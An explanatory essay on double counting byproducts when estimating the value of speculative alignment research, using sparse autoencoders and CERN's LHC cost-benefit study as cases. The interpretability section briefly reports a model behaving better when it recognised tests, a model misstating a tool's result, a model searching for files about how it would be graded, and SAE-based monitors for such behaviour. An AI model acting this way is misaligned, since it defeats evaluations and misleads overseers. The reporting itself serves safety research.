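# Counting byproducts twice when estimating the expected value of speculative alignment research

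## What counting a byproduct twice means

Alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Some of it consists of long-shot research agendas, each aimed at one stated goal. One such goal is a full mechanical understanding of a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI systems. Such an agenda will probably fall short, and a funder has to weigh its small chance of a large gain against safer projects with smaller potential gains.

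The usual way to do so is to estimate an expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the products. The *Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance on assessing public spending, describes this calculation and warns that the probabilities are often subjective and hard to estimate. Some philanthropic funders reason the same way. Coefficient Giving, the American funder known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, backs both organisations with proven records and individual researchers with speculative ideas, and expects a disproportionate share of the good it does to come from a few successes.

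Research also produces useful things besides its stated goal. A team that sets out to understand a neural network may write software that other teams adopt, train people who go on to other work, or develop a concept that others can use. An estimator who adds the value of these byproducts to the value of success can easily count the same gain twice, an error called double counting. The total then exceeds the difference the project makes. Byproducts are prone to this error because much of their value lies in helping something else succeed, and the estimate often counts that success separately.

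### Why estimators add byproducts

For many projects, an estimate can leave byproducts out. Open Philanthropy's *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking* describes a grant for a trial of atorvastatin, a cheap cholesterol drug, as an addition to standard tuberculosis treatment. The funder estimated that bringing the drug into use a year earlier would be worth 54 billion units, where one unit is the benefit of giving a dollar to someone in the United States who earns $50,000 a year. It multiplied this by a 40% chance that the remaining trials would succeed and divided by $7 million, its rough figure for all the research and rollout still to come. This gave a return of about 3,000 units per dollar, against a required return of about 2,000. The grant also paid for work on a new sweat-based test for tuberculosis, which the estimate didn't count. Leaving it out did no harm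 because the estimated return already exceeded the requirement.

A speculative agenda will probably fail. If the chance of success is one in twenty, then in nineteen cases out of twenty the byproducts are all that the money buys, and an estimate that omits them treats those cases as worthless. Similarly, in its *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024) instructs analysts to count every effect on welfare when they calculate a regulation's net benefits, whether or not the effect was the regulation's purpose.

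Open Philanthropy takes a middle position by weighing what it calls "unknown upside" alongside the calculation. Its example is projects in emerging fields that build infrastructure or expertise whose effects may come only years later. The estimator then does not have to make up a number, but a grantmaker may still double count by giving extra weight to expertise that the calculation has already valued through the chance of success.

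Adding a byproduct's value is therefore correct only if the project actually causes the byproduct and no other term in the sum already includes that value.

### The reference formula

Both conditions follow from one formula:

Expected net value = the sum, over all outcomes, of probability × (value with the project − value without it) − cost

The term in brackets is the counterfactual value of an outcome. "Without it" means the world as it would have developed had nobody funded the project, not the world as it was the day before the project started. The EPA requires this distinction for its baseline, the forecast against which it measures a regulation. A researcher who spends three years on an agenda will learn things, but she might have learned half of them in another job, in which case only the other half counts toward the agenda's value. For the same reason, Open Philanthropy assumes that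 its research grants bring technologies forward, by two to seven years in most of its estimates, rather than create technologies that would never have existed otherwise.

An estimate can be split into any set of lines that adds up to what the formula gives. A funder may well want a line for each byproduct, if only to see which ones matter. EPA applies a similar test, the "adding-up condition", to regulations it issues one after another. The benefits of several small regulations, estimated separately, should sum to the benefits of the same measures estimated jointly as one large regulation. If the separate estimates sum to more, some benefit has probably been counted twice.

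### An invented agenda

Suppose an agenda costs $10 million and a separate $2 million fellowship budget trains its staff. The values below are in millions of dollars, or in units a funder would regard as equivalent. The agenda has a 0.05 probability of reaching its goal, and success is worth 400, including the value of any byproducts. If the agenda fails, it still leaves a tool worth 4 to people outside it, trained people worth 6 and a concept worth 5. These figures are already counterfactual, so the tool's 4 is what outsiders gain over whatever they would have used instead.

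The success branch then contributes 0.05 × 400 = 20, and the failure branch contributes 0.95 × (4 + 6 + 5) = 14.25. Their sum, 34.25, is the joint value of the agenda and the fellowship, meaning the value of having both rather than neither. Because this benefit comes from both budgets, we subtract their combined cost of 12, which leaves a net value of 22.25.

More than two fifths of the benefit comes from the failure branch. An estimator who left out the byproducts would get 20 and reject the agenda at any joint cost between 20 and 34.25, even though it would have been worth the money.

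The benefit depends on the baseline as well as the probabilities. If another group would have released an equally good tool anyway, the tool's value of 4 drops out of both branches and the benefit falls to 30.25, even though the agenda's staff did the same work.

### How the total reaches 52

Now take an estimator who knows all these facts and simply lists everything good that the two budgets produce.

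| Line | Careless entry | Sound entry | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Tool | 12 | 3.80 | 8.20 |
| People, under the agenda | 6 | 5.70 | 0.30 |
| People, under the fellowship | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Concept | 5 | 4.75 | 0.25 |
| Concept, under a later agenda | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 52 | 34.25 | 17.75 |

The sound entries are one way to record the 34.25. Other accounting rules divide the same total differently among the lines, but none can make it 52.

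The largest error is in the value of the tool. Outsiders gain 4 from it, and the agenda's own staff also use it, which raises their chance of success from 0.03 to 0.05. The estimator values that increase at 0.02 × 400 = 8, adds the 4 and enters the tool at 12. But the success line already includes the 8, because the estimator calculated it as 0.05 × 400 = 20. Listing the 8 under the tool would be correct if the success line were lowered to 0.03 × 400 = 12.

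Transport planners can make the same mistake when they estimate the benefits of roads and railways. A new line shortens journeys to a town, which makes land there more expensive. A scheme's backers can count the faster journeys or the higher land price as a benefit, but not both. The British magazine Prospect gives this as a famous example of double counting, an error it calls "surprisingly difficult to avoid". The higher land price is a consequence of the faster journeys, much as part of the agenda's chance of success is a consequence of the tool.

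The researchers are counted twice when the people running two budgets both claim them as a result. The agenda's managers say their project formed a group of capable researchers, worth 6, and the fellowship's organisers claim the same group and the same 6. Both claims can be accurate when each budget is assessed alone. If the researchers needed both the training and the work to develop, removing either budget would lose the whole 6. But a funder who adds the two claims gets 12, when there is only one group, worth 6. How much credit each budget deserves is a separate question, and the answer doesn't change the joint value.

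Estimates for real training programmes make claims of this kind. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, covers a fellowship, an undergraduate course in machine learning safety, a university student group and research stipends. It measures their benefit in "Quality-Adjusted Research Years", so it credits a training budget with research that the students go on to do. This is reasonable for comparing programmes, but it counts the research twice if the same years also appear in the estimate for the agenda that hires the students and a funder adds the two estimates. For regulations that work together towards one objective, EPA recommends a single analysis where the timing allows it, with a baseline in which none of them exists. Treating the agenda and its fellowship as one project of 12 applies the same advice.

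Part of the concept's value is counted twice because that part comes later. The concept is worth 5 to people outside the agenda, and 3 of that 5 is the help it will give to one later agenda. The estimator records the 5, then adds a line for the later agenda and counts the 3 again there.

EPA faced a similar problem in March 2005, when it issued a rule on sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides from power plants. The equipment that plants needed to comply also reduced their mercury emissions. Five days later, EPA issued a second rule, on mercury itself. Its analysis of the mercury rule included the reductions from the earlier rule in the baseline, which made the mercury rule's own contribution look much smaller. By the same logic, the estimate for the later agenda should start from a world in which the concept already exists and count only what the agenda adds.

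When a river clean-up improves the water without making it fit for swimming, the agency lets analysts either give that improvement its own value or wait to count a benefit until the river is swimmable. But if they credited the partial gain to an earlier rule, they cannot give a later rule full credit for making the river swimmable.

The remaining 0.75 has a different source. The estimator adds the byproducts at their full values of 4, 6 and 5 to every outcome, but the 400 for success already includes them. The excess is 0.05 × 15 = 0.75, which the table spreads over three lines. It is small only because success is unlikely. At a probability of one half, the same error would add 7.5.

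The total excess is 17.75, made up of 8 for the tool, 6 for the people, 3 for the concept and 0.75 for confusing the two branches. This is large enough to change a funding decision. With the excess included, the two budgets together would look worth funding at any cost up to 52, but at a cost of 45 they would lose 10.75.

### Overestimates and ordinary uncertainty

A total can be too high without any double counting. Suppose an optimistic estimator puts the chance of success at 0.10 when it is really 0.05. The benefit comes out at 40 + 13.5 = 53.5, even higher than the careless 52. But this estimate counts every gain once, so correcting the probability is enough to fix it. The UK government calls errors of this sort optimism bias. Its standard remedy is for analysts to reduce their estimated benefits and raise their estimated costs by percentages based, where possible, on the errors in past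 forecasts.

A flat percentage cut is a poor remedy for double counting, because the error favors projects with more byproducts to list. Suppose a rival project costs the same 12, has no byproducts and yields a soundly estimated benefit of 40. It is better than the first project, whose correct figure is 34.25, but the careless estimate of 52 puts the first project ahead. Cutting both estimates by a third gives about 34.7 for the first project and 26.7 for the rival, so the wrong project still ranks first.

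Uncertainty is also different from double counting. When Open Philanthropy reviewed its tuberculosis estimate more than a year after making the grant, it put the chance of success closer to 30% than 40% and the time gained closer to three years than one. It also put widespread adoption about 18 years away, whereas the original estimate had covered only the period up to the end of the final trial, about eight years away. Two of these revisions lower the estimated value and one raises it, and large revisions like these are to be expected in forecasts about research. The usual way to express this kind of uncertainty is to give a range. If the invented agenda's chance of success could be anything from 0.02 to 0.10, its benefit lies between 22.7 and 53.5.

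Double counting shifts the whole range upward. If the estimator's other entries stay the same, the double-counted total runs from 40 to 72 over the same probabilities, and the excess barely changes, from 17.3 at one end to 18.5 at the other. A pilot study that settled the true chance of success would narrow both ranges but not remove the gap between them. The estimator can find the error without new data by checking how the lines depend on one another. For instance, if success were worth nothing, the 8 in the tool's line would fall to zero.

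## Interpretability tools and the goal of understanding a whole model

Mechanistic interpretability, a real field that studies how neural networks compute their outputs, has a goal much like the invented agenda's. Its most ambitious aim is to reverse-engineer a network completely. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes this as a full specification of the computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode, the outline programmers write before the code itself. With such a specification, people could check why a model behaves as it does instead of guessing from its behaviour.

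Researchers have built tools to try to understand whole models, and people with more modest aims now use some of them too. A prominent example is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Someone estimating the expected value of this research can count the SAE's value twice, once through the chance of understanding a whole model and again as a byproduct.

### What a sparse autoencoder does

As a language model reads, each layer of the network represents each word or word fragment as a long list of numbers, called activations. A person can rarely make sense of any one of these numbers. An SAE is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations. It converts them into a list of other numbers, called features, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from the features alone. Training minimises this quantity:

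Training loss = reconstruction error + λ × number of active features

Reconstruction error measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the originals. The constant λ sets the penalty for using many features at once. This keeps only a few features active for any word, and researchers hope each one corresponds to a concept a person would recognise. To label a feature, they read the passages that activate it most strongly. They can also ask a language model to write a description, then check how well it predicts the feature's activity on other text.

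If the features found by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were the units the model actually computes with, researchers could describe the model by tracing how those features affect one another. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs partly for this reason. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that the team saw SAEs as a possible way to make any activation readable.

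Later evidence has weakened that hope. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of those features while explaining about 71% of the variation in the data. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well and still miss most of the concepts behind them. Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind did much of this work, told Robert Wiblin in a 2025 interview that the most ambitious version of interpretability was probably dead.

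### Uses short of the goal

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the DeepMind team reported on whether SAEs helped with a practical task, detecting prompts in which a user asks for something harmful. A common method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples how much weight to give each activation. The team compared this with probes that could use only a few SAE features. They expected the SAE probes to cope better with unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that relies on a few meaningful concepts is less able to learn accidental patterns.

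The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets. Some test prompts contained kinds of jailbreaks (wording that tricks a model into dropping its refusals) that were absent from the training examples. Others only looked harmful, such as a request for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous instruction. The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 1 means ranking every harmful prompt above every harmless one and 0.5 is chance. Probes with a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. Probes with about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

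The SAEs did help the team find a fault in its data. One feature that separated harmful from harmless examples was responding to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such differences before the comparison, which probably improved the linear probe as well. Anyone who credits SAEs with the cleaner data and the linear probe with its full score would count that improvement twice.

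Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested what SAEs add to other methods. They built combined classifiers with and without SAE probes, and the SAE probes brought no consistent improvement. Simpler tools also found faulty data about as well as SAEs did. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they report that early gains repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong alternative.

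Smith and colleagues stopped prioritizing basic SAE research but kept SAEs as one tool among others. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) reported in December 2025 that the team had turned from complete reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress on current models.

One of its examples is Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model that showed no misaligned behaviour in the company's usual tests because it had become good at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a pattern associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best pattern came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Google DeepMind concluded that SAEs are more useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for than for studying something already identified.

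In a 2025 exercise that seemed to show SAEs in that role, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and colleagues who didn't know the goal tried to uncover it. Google DeepMind lists extracting a hidden goal among the successes of SAEs. But Sam Marks, one of the researchers behind the exercise, later noted that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning, had also worked well. The SAEs did succeed in the exercise, but they added less than it first appeared.

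Anthropic used SAEs in its safety checks of Claude Opus 4.6. The model's *System Card* (2026), a public report on its abilities and risks, describes an SAE trained on a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. Staff chose features for concepts such as deception and distress, then monitored them on a sample of training transcripts. In one test, a tool returned 492 for a problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model claimed that the tool had returned 491. Features related to deception were active. A different method, the attribution graph, traces how features influence one another and the output. It suggested a more innocent explanation, that the model had worked out the answer while reading the question and used that instead of the tool's result.

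Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes how the company applied the monitoring on a larger scale. Staff flagged a transcript when a chosen feature's peak activity reached the 99th percentile of a reference set. Claude then sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded cases such as a model merely reading about deception, and people reviewed the most worrying groups. In one episode, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched for files that might reveal how its work would be graded. Anthropic sometimes corrected training problems it found this way. The card presents the episodes as case studies, so they don't show how many of these problems a cheaper monitor would have caught.

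### Removing the tool

As with the invented agenda's tool, the chance of success already includes any help that SAEs give towards the goal. The estimator counts that help twice if they also estimate how much worse off the field would be without SAEs and add the whole amount as a separate benefit. That amount includes the value of data checks and training monitors, but also the value of faster progress towards the goal, which the estimate has already counted.

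The removal test prevents this double counting. The estimator imagines that nobody built the tool, assumes researchers would use the next best method and spend the time saved on other work, and recalculates every line. The result below is for the invented agenda, whose tool raises the chance of success from 0.03 to 0.05 and is worth 4 to outsiders.

| Line | With the tool | Without the tool | Loss on removal |
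|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 20 | 11.88 | 8.12 |
| Tool | 3.80 | 0 | 3.80 |
| People | 5.70 | 5.82 | −0.12 |
| Concept | 4.75 | 4.85 | −0.10 |
| Total | 34.25 | 22.55 | 11.70 |

Success is worth 396 without the tool, because the original 400 included the 4 that outsiders gain. The lines for people and the concept rise slightly because they cover the failure branch, which becomes more likely. The tool contributes 11.70, more than two thirds of it in the success line. The estimator may enter the full 11.70 in the tool's own line only after changing every other line to its value without the tool.

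The test also helps when new evidence arrives. If researchers learn that a tool doesn't bring the goal closer, the chance of success falls. An estimator who has counted the tool's contribution twice must correct both entries, and may well miss one.

It isn't always clear which line a negative result should change. Marks argued that even a perfect SAE, one that broke activations into understandable concepts with nothing missing, might not beat an ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts. If so, the DeepMind experiment provides little evidence about whether SAEs can help explain a whole model, and an estimator should mainly lower the value of their practical uses. Nanda replied that a gap as large as the one his team found implied that the SAEs had missed the right concepts. If he is right, the estimator should lower the success line too. He had also changed his mind because of failures at other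 tasks and flaws in the SAEs themselves, so the wider evidence supports lowering both lines, even if this one experiment doesn't.

The answer also depends on how much research the estimator removes from the counterfactual. The attribution graph that suggested an innocent explanation for Claude Opus 4.6's claim used crosscoders, close relatives of SAEs. Without SAEs alone, Anthropic would still have the graph, but without the whole family of methods it would have neither the warning nor the means of checking it. A funder deciding whether to pay for one more SAE project should remove only that project, while one judging the past value of the whole approach should remove the family.

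### One capability under several headings

An estimate can also count a single capability several times under different names. Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022) collects 19 arguments for how the field could reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. He wrote it in one to three hours and warned that some of the entries "overlap substantially". He doesn't assign monetary values to the arguments or add them up, so the list itself contains no double counting. But a funder who used it as a template, put a value on every entry and added up the values would count the same gains more than once.

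| Headings in the list | What they share | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing; auditing for deception | Checks on a model after training | Finding deception requires less complete understanding |
| Intervening on training; auditing a training run | Early detection of misalignment | Developers correct the model or stop the run |
| Improving human feedback; informed oversight | Training a model to do the right thing for the right reasons | Informed oversight covers training schemes that work in repeated steps |
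| Norm setting; enabling regulation | Outside pressure on companies to inspect their models | The pressure comes from industry expectations or from law |
| Better prediction of future systems; forecasting discontinuities | Knowledge of how abilities change as models grow | Forecasting discontinuities covers only sudden changes |

Auditing and auditing for deception overlap, because anyone who can audit a model fully can also find deception in it. In the success branch, auditing for deception therefore adds no further value. Nanda included it for worlds where interpretability proves harder than he hoped and researchers can inspect only parts of a model. An estimator can include both without double counting by placing full auditing in the success branch and partial auditing in the failure branch, each with its own probability.

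Norms and regulation lead more companies to audit their models, so part of their value comes from those extra audits. To count that value only once, an estimator can forecast how many companies would do audits with and without the norms and regulation, and value the audits accordingly.

Suppose that checking models before release accounts for 250 of the 400 that success is worth in the invented agenda. An estimator might enter the 250 under auditing, then add 200 under auditing for deception and 100 under regulation, although the 250 already includes both. With the remaining 150, success appears to be worth 700. At a probability of 0.05, its contribution to the expected value becomes 35 instead of 20.

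Double counting would be worst among the most popular arguments for interpretability. When Nanda asked a discussion group to rate the arguments, the members put faster alignment research first, auditing for deception second and auditing third.

Other headings describe capabilities separate from auditing. "Microscope AI" means training a system on a difficult task, studying how it does the task, and using that knowledge without deploying the system as an agent. Science could gain from this even if no model were ever dangerous. Better prediction is also separate, because it concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

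Even separate capabilities can overlap if they prevent the same disaster. Suppose an audit would prevent it with probability 0.2 and better prediction would independently prevent it with probability 0.1. Together they prevent it with probability 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.02 = 0.28, because in 2% of cases both would have worked. The estimator should multiply the value of preventing the disaster by 0.28, not by 0.3, which counts those cases twice.

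Some headings depend on each other. In a reply to the *Longlist*, Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, argued that an audit helps only if its evidence persuades other developers or gains time that makes a difference. If the audit finds that a model is safe, he reasoned, the model would have been safe anyway. If it finds that the model is dangerous, the company holds it back, but someone else may release a similar one. Another commenter objected that a company with a lead over its rivals could use the extra time to fix its own model.

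Shah later added that he had undersold audits, because rivals may feel less pressure to race a company if they know it inspects its models closely. Much of the value of auditing would then depend on cooperation between companies, which has a separate heading in the list, and that cooperation may depend on the audits. If both are necessary, the sum should include their joint value only once, as with the invented agenda and its fellowship.

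### When a use is additional

Leaving out every practical use of a tool would also be a mistake. Researchers used sparse autoencoders to clean datasets and monitor training while complete understanding of a model was still far off, so these benefits don't depend on reaching it. A use adds to the expected value if it would be worth something even if complete understanding were worth nothing, but only by as much as it improves on the next best method.

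On this definition, detecting harmful prompts adds nothing to the value of SAEs, since the linear probe did better. Finding faults in data probably adds a little, because simpler methods did about as well but someone would still have had to think of using them. Monitoring training could add more. Its additional value comes from catching problems that Anthropic's other ways of reading activations would have missed, and nobody has published how many there were.

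The argument that interpretability adds more value rests on tasks that other methods can't do well. Marks attributes only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering unanticipated problems, and most of the rest to overseeing a model's reasoning when no available data isolate the part that matters. His example is a classifier that reads biographies and relies improperly on gender. Researchers can find the features for gender and switch them off without labelled examples that separate gender from everything else. However, he acknowledges that deleting gendered words also worked well in that case. Another participant doubted that suitable data would often be lacking if researchers put as much effort into collecting it as into interpretability.

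Some uses may be impossible to predict. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody can say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will matter, and gave Newton and Darwin as examples. This is a reason to include some value for unforeseen uses in the estimate. That value should exclude uses that would contribute by helping the agenda reach its goal, because the chance of success already accounts for them.

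Whether a use of a tool counts as a byproduct depends on its purpose, regardless of who employs the user. If another laboratory uses an SAE in its own attempt to understand a whole network, the benefit should be counted in that attempt's chance of success, and a funder who supports both projects should not count it again as a byproduct. The estimate for the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, uses a simpler rule for software and counts only its value to outside users.

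## CERN's estimate for the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a 27-kilometre ring of magnets, mostly about a hundred metres underground, on the French-Swiss border. It accelerates two beams of protons almost to the speed of light and collides them so that physicists can study the debris. CERN built it between 1993 and 2008. In 2012 physicists working there announced the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle that theorists had predicted in 1964. Nobody knows whether the discovery will ever have a practical use.

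An estimator can't put a figure on the collider's main goal, but the collider's byproducts are easier to value. Florio, Forte and Sirtori (2016) valued them in *Forecasting the Socio-Economic Impact of the Large Hadron Collider* and gave the future uses of discoveries a value of zero. A team in Milan made the estimate using CERN's accounts and working with its staff, so it is not CERN's own. It covers 1993 to 2025, when the collider was due to close.

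### The formula and its lines

The team calculated the net value as follows:

Net value = the sum, over all years, of (publications + spillovers + training + cultural effects − costs) / 1.03^(years after 2013) + public value of knowledge

Spillovers are the gains that firms and other organisations make from technology and know-how developed for the collider. Cultural effects are the benefits to visitors and to people who follow news about it. The public value of knowledge is what people would pay for discoveries they never expect to use. The estimate divides money by 1.03 for each year after 2013 and multiplies it by 1.03 for each year before, so earlier money counts for more.

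| Line | Billions of euros | Share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 5.5 | 41% |
| Technological spillovers | 5.3 | 39% |
| Public value of knowledge | 3.2 | 24% |
| Cultural effects | 2.1 | 16% |
| Publications | 0.28 | 2% |
| Total benefit | 16.4 | 121% |
| Cost | 13.5 | 100% |
| Net value | 2.9 | 21% |

The cost covers construction, operation and all staff except scientists, at CERN and in the four main experiments (the international groups that run the detectors). The team charged the collider with only 10% of CERN's general overheads, because the LHC had raised them only to some extent. The net value would stay positive until that share reached 75%.

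To allow for uncertainty, the team let 19 quantities vary at random within set ranges and recalculated the net value 10,000 times. Fewer than 9% of the results were negative. The results ranged from −6.2 to 11.6 billion, with a standard deviation of 2.1 billion, according to *A CBA model for research infrastructures* (Florio, 2015), slides for an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) workshop.

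The full model also has a term for unpredictable uses of discoveries, but the team set it to zero. Their example is Einstein's theory of relativity, which every GPS device now relies on, though nobody could have put a price on that use in 1905. In Symmetry's *The value of basic research*, Forte, the physicist on the team, says the main goal "is priceless and therefore has no price attached".

Zero is almost certainly too low a value for the discoveries, but it prevents one kind of double counting. If an estimate leaves out the value of the discoveries, it can't count a tool's contribution to them twice. The same rule would give the invented agenda a benefit of 15, because its tool, people and concept are worth 4 + 6 + 5 whether or not it reaches its goal. Subtracting the joint cost of 12 leaves a net value of 3 instead of 22.25. The agenda would still be worth funding, but if the joint cost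 were 16, a funder using this rule would wrongly reject it.

Florio and colleagues concede that people who said they would pay for new knowledge may partly have had its possible uses in mind. Adding a value for future uses to the 16.4 billion could therefore count part of that value twice, so the line for public value should be adjusted first.

### Cancelling papers against pay

Scientists benefit from being able to publish, but papers have no useful market price. The team therefore valued each paper at its production cost, mainly the scientists' time. By this rule, the papers by LHC scientists are worth exactly what those scientists earned while producing them, so the team left both amounts out, and the 13.5 billion includes no pay for scientists.

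Suppose the invented agenda's staff also wrote papers worth 2, and that pay for writing them made up 2 of the 12 in joint costs. The benefit is then 36.25 and the net value is 24.25. A funder who leaves out both the papers' value and the pay for writing them gets the same net value, 34.25 − 10 = 24.25. Leaving out only the pay would make the net value 2 too high.

Cancelling changes the ratio of benefit to cost. In this example the ratio is 3.0 with the papers included and 3.4 without them. The LHC's ratio of 1.2 is also higher than it would be if the scientists' pay were counted as a cost and their papers as a benefit. This matters to a funder who ranks projects by their ratios.

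The method spared the team from working out the pay of about 10,000 scientists at hundreds of institutions. Its weakness is that an output valued at its cost can never show a loss. *Projecting the socio-economic impact of a Big Science Center* (Bastianin, Del Bo and colleagues, 2022), a later study of the collider's upgrade, put the cost of one LHC paper at about €11,000 and the number of papers up to 2025 at 22,886, which makes all the papers together worth about €250 million. But 10,000 scientists on the average salary in Florio's slides, €59,289, earn about €590 million a year. Even if they spent only a tenth of their time on the collider, five years of pay for that work would exceed the combined value of the papers.

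The gap arises because the €11,000 price assumes that a scientist contributes to 3.5 papers a year, but LHC scientists published 2,008 papers in 2013, about one for every five of them. The cancellation therefore holds only if an LHC paper is worth many times as much as an ordinary one. If it isn't, some of the scientists' pay belongs in the costs, and adding a few billion euros of it would eliminate the surplus.

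The cancelled pay may also cover hours that scientists spent writing software or supervising students. The estimate treats those hours as if they had produced papers worth what the scientists were paid, then counts the software and the training again as separate benefits. The size of this double count depends on how the scientists divided their time. Florio's slides assume that an average scientist spends 65% of working time on research. If the same were true of LHC scientists, up to 35% of their pay would have no papers to offset it.

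The estimate does include a line for outsiders' papers that cite LHC papers, and the team divided the credit to avoid double counting. A typical paper cites 35 others, so Florio's slides credit each LHC paper with one thirty-fifth of the cost of the paper that cites it, or €315. If each of the 35 cited papers received full credit, the same work would count 35 times. The slides add €99 for the three hours that an author spends reading each cited paper. The cost of writing the new paper presumably already includes those hours, so there is probably a small overlap. It hardly matters, because the whole line is worth only 0.28 billion.

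### Payments, suppliers and software

CERN pays some of the experiments' expenses, so adding the experiments' spending to CERN's would count that money twice. The team therefore subtracted CERN's payments from the experiments' costs. Otherwise, the estimate would have understated the collider's net value.

Many of the firms that supplied magnets, electronics and cables made a profit on the work. The team did not count those profits as a benefit. It assumed that the firms had no idle capacity, which means they could have earned similar profits from other customers. The estimate counts only the extra profits that suppliers made afterwards by selling to others, thanks to what they had learned:

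Extra profit = high-tech orders × 3 × 13.1%

According to earlier surveys of CERN's suppliers, each euro of high-tech orders leads to €3 of extra sales over the following years. The average profit margin of 1,480 comparable companies is 13.1%, so an order of €100 brings in €300 of later sales and about €39 of profit. The team counted only orders that called for advanced technology, which it put at 35% of CERN's spending on suppliers and 58% of the experiments'. These profits make up about 38% of the spillovers, or €2.0 billion.

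The other 62%, about €3.3 billion, comes from two free programs. Physicists use one of them, ROOT, to analyse the collider's very large sets of data. By 2013 about 25,000 people outside physics also used it, mostly in finance. The team counted only these outside users and expected 55,000 of them by 2025. It estimated that each saves about €1,500 a year on commercial software, for a period most likely between three and ten years. Physicists save money too, but their savings help produce papers and discoveries, whose value the estimate cancels or sets to zero. Counting those savings would add that value back under another line. The correct entry for the invented agenda's tool likewise counts only outside users.

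GEANT4 simulates how particles pass through matter. Space agencies use it, and so do medical researchers who study radiation damage to DNA. By 2013 it had cost about €35 million to develop, and CERN had paid half. The team identified about 50 research centres, agencies and firms that use it routinely, 38 of which had helped to write it. The team credited each of the 38 with €17.5 million divided by 38, or €0.46 million, and each of the other 12 with the full €35 million. Crediting the 38 with the full amount would have treated their own work as a gift from CERN.

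Florio and colleagues describe the €0.46 million as what each centre contributed. Because CERN paid exactly half the cost, the figure also equals each centre's share of CERN's half. This second reading makes better sense, because CERN saved the 38 centres the €17.5 million they would otherwise have had to cover between them. If CERN had paid 80% of the cost, the two readings would give different results, and only the second would measure the benefit.

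### What may still overlap

These steps deal with the most obvious duplicates, but some lines may still count the same gain. The overlap between two lines cannot exceed the smaller one, which limits the possible double counting even without new data.

Training is the largest benefit in the estimate, and it may also include some double counting. The team expected about 36,800 students and young researchers to work on the LHC by 2025. It surveyed 384 current and former students and asked how much the experience had added, or would add, to their salaries. Former students put the gain at 9.3% on average. The team then added 2.5 percentage points, because 14% of former students had moved to better-paid jobs in industry and elsewhere, and applied the total of 11.8% to a 40-year career. But a former student who had left physics for a bank might well have already included the effect of that move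 in his answer. If the 9.3% includes such effects, the extra 2.5 points count them twice, and about a fifth of the training benefit, or €1.2 billion, is double counting.

Salaries and suppliers' profits could overlap if suppliers hire former LHC students. A firm that earns more because it employs skilled people splits the gain between their pay and its own profit. Adding the two is correct if the profit is calculated after subtracting the higher pay. But the team used the margins of comparable companies, which pay ordinary wages, so its profit figure may include some money that went to the former students as salary. On the team's assumptions, fewer than a quarter of former students go into industry. Even if all of those worked for CERN's suppliers, the overlap would be at most about €1.3 billion. Most probably work elsewhere, so the overlap is likely to be far smaller.

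Public interest in the collider appears in two lines of the estimate, cultural effects and the public value of knowledge. For cultural effects, the team valued the time people spent on LHC news on two days, in September 2008 when the collider first ran and in July 2012 when physicists announced the Higgs boson. It assumed an audience of about 500 million, two minutes per person and €17 an hour. The same line covers visits to CERN, websites and social media. For the public value of knowledge, interviewers gave 1,027 students in Italy, Spain, France and the United Kingdom a one-page summary of the LHC and asked whether they would pay nothing, €0.50, €1 or €2 a year towards its research for 30 years. Of these students, 73% were willing to pay something. Some of them may have been thinking of the pleasure of reading about discoveries, which the cultural line already includes.

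This overlap is probably small. More than half of the cultural line comes from visitors to CERN and its travelling exhibitions, which leaves about €0.8 billion for news and online media. The public value line counts only people with a university-level education, about 18% of adults in the countries it covers, and sets everyone else's willingness to pay at zero. The questionnaire asked whether respondents had visited CERN, so the team could have checked for part of the overlap by excluding those who had.

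If all three overlaps were at their maximum, they would total €3.3 billion, more than the €2.9 billion surplus. A more realistic total might be the €1.2 billion for changes of job plus a few hundred million for the other two. Removing the €1.2 billion alone would lower the average net value to about €1.7 billion and, with the same spread of results, raise the chance of a negative net value from under 9% to roughly 21%. The random draws can't account for overlap, because they vary the size of each line but assume that the lines are separate.

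An overlap would erase the surplus if it removed 53% of the training benefits (equivalent to cutting the salary gain from 11.8% to about 5.6%), 55% of the spillovers, or 18% of all benefits combined. An estimator with a larger surplus could ignore overlaps of this size, but this surplus is too small.

### Doubtful prices

Some entries in the estimate are open to doubt even though they count nothing twice. The most important is GEANT4. The team converted its users' savings into yearly amounts and extended them to 2025, for a total of €2.8 billion. That is most of the estimated value of software and almost as large as the whole surplus. This assumes that each of the 12 centres that did not help write the program would otherwise have spent the program's full cost on an equivalent.

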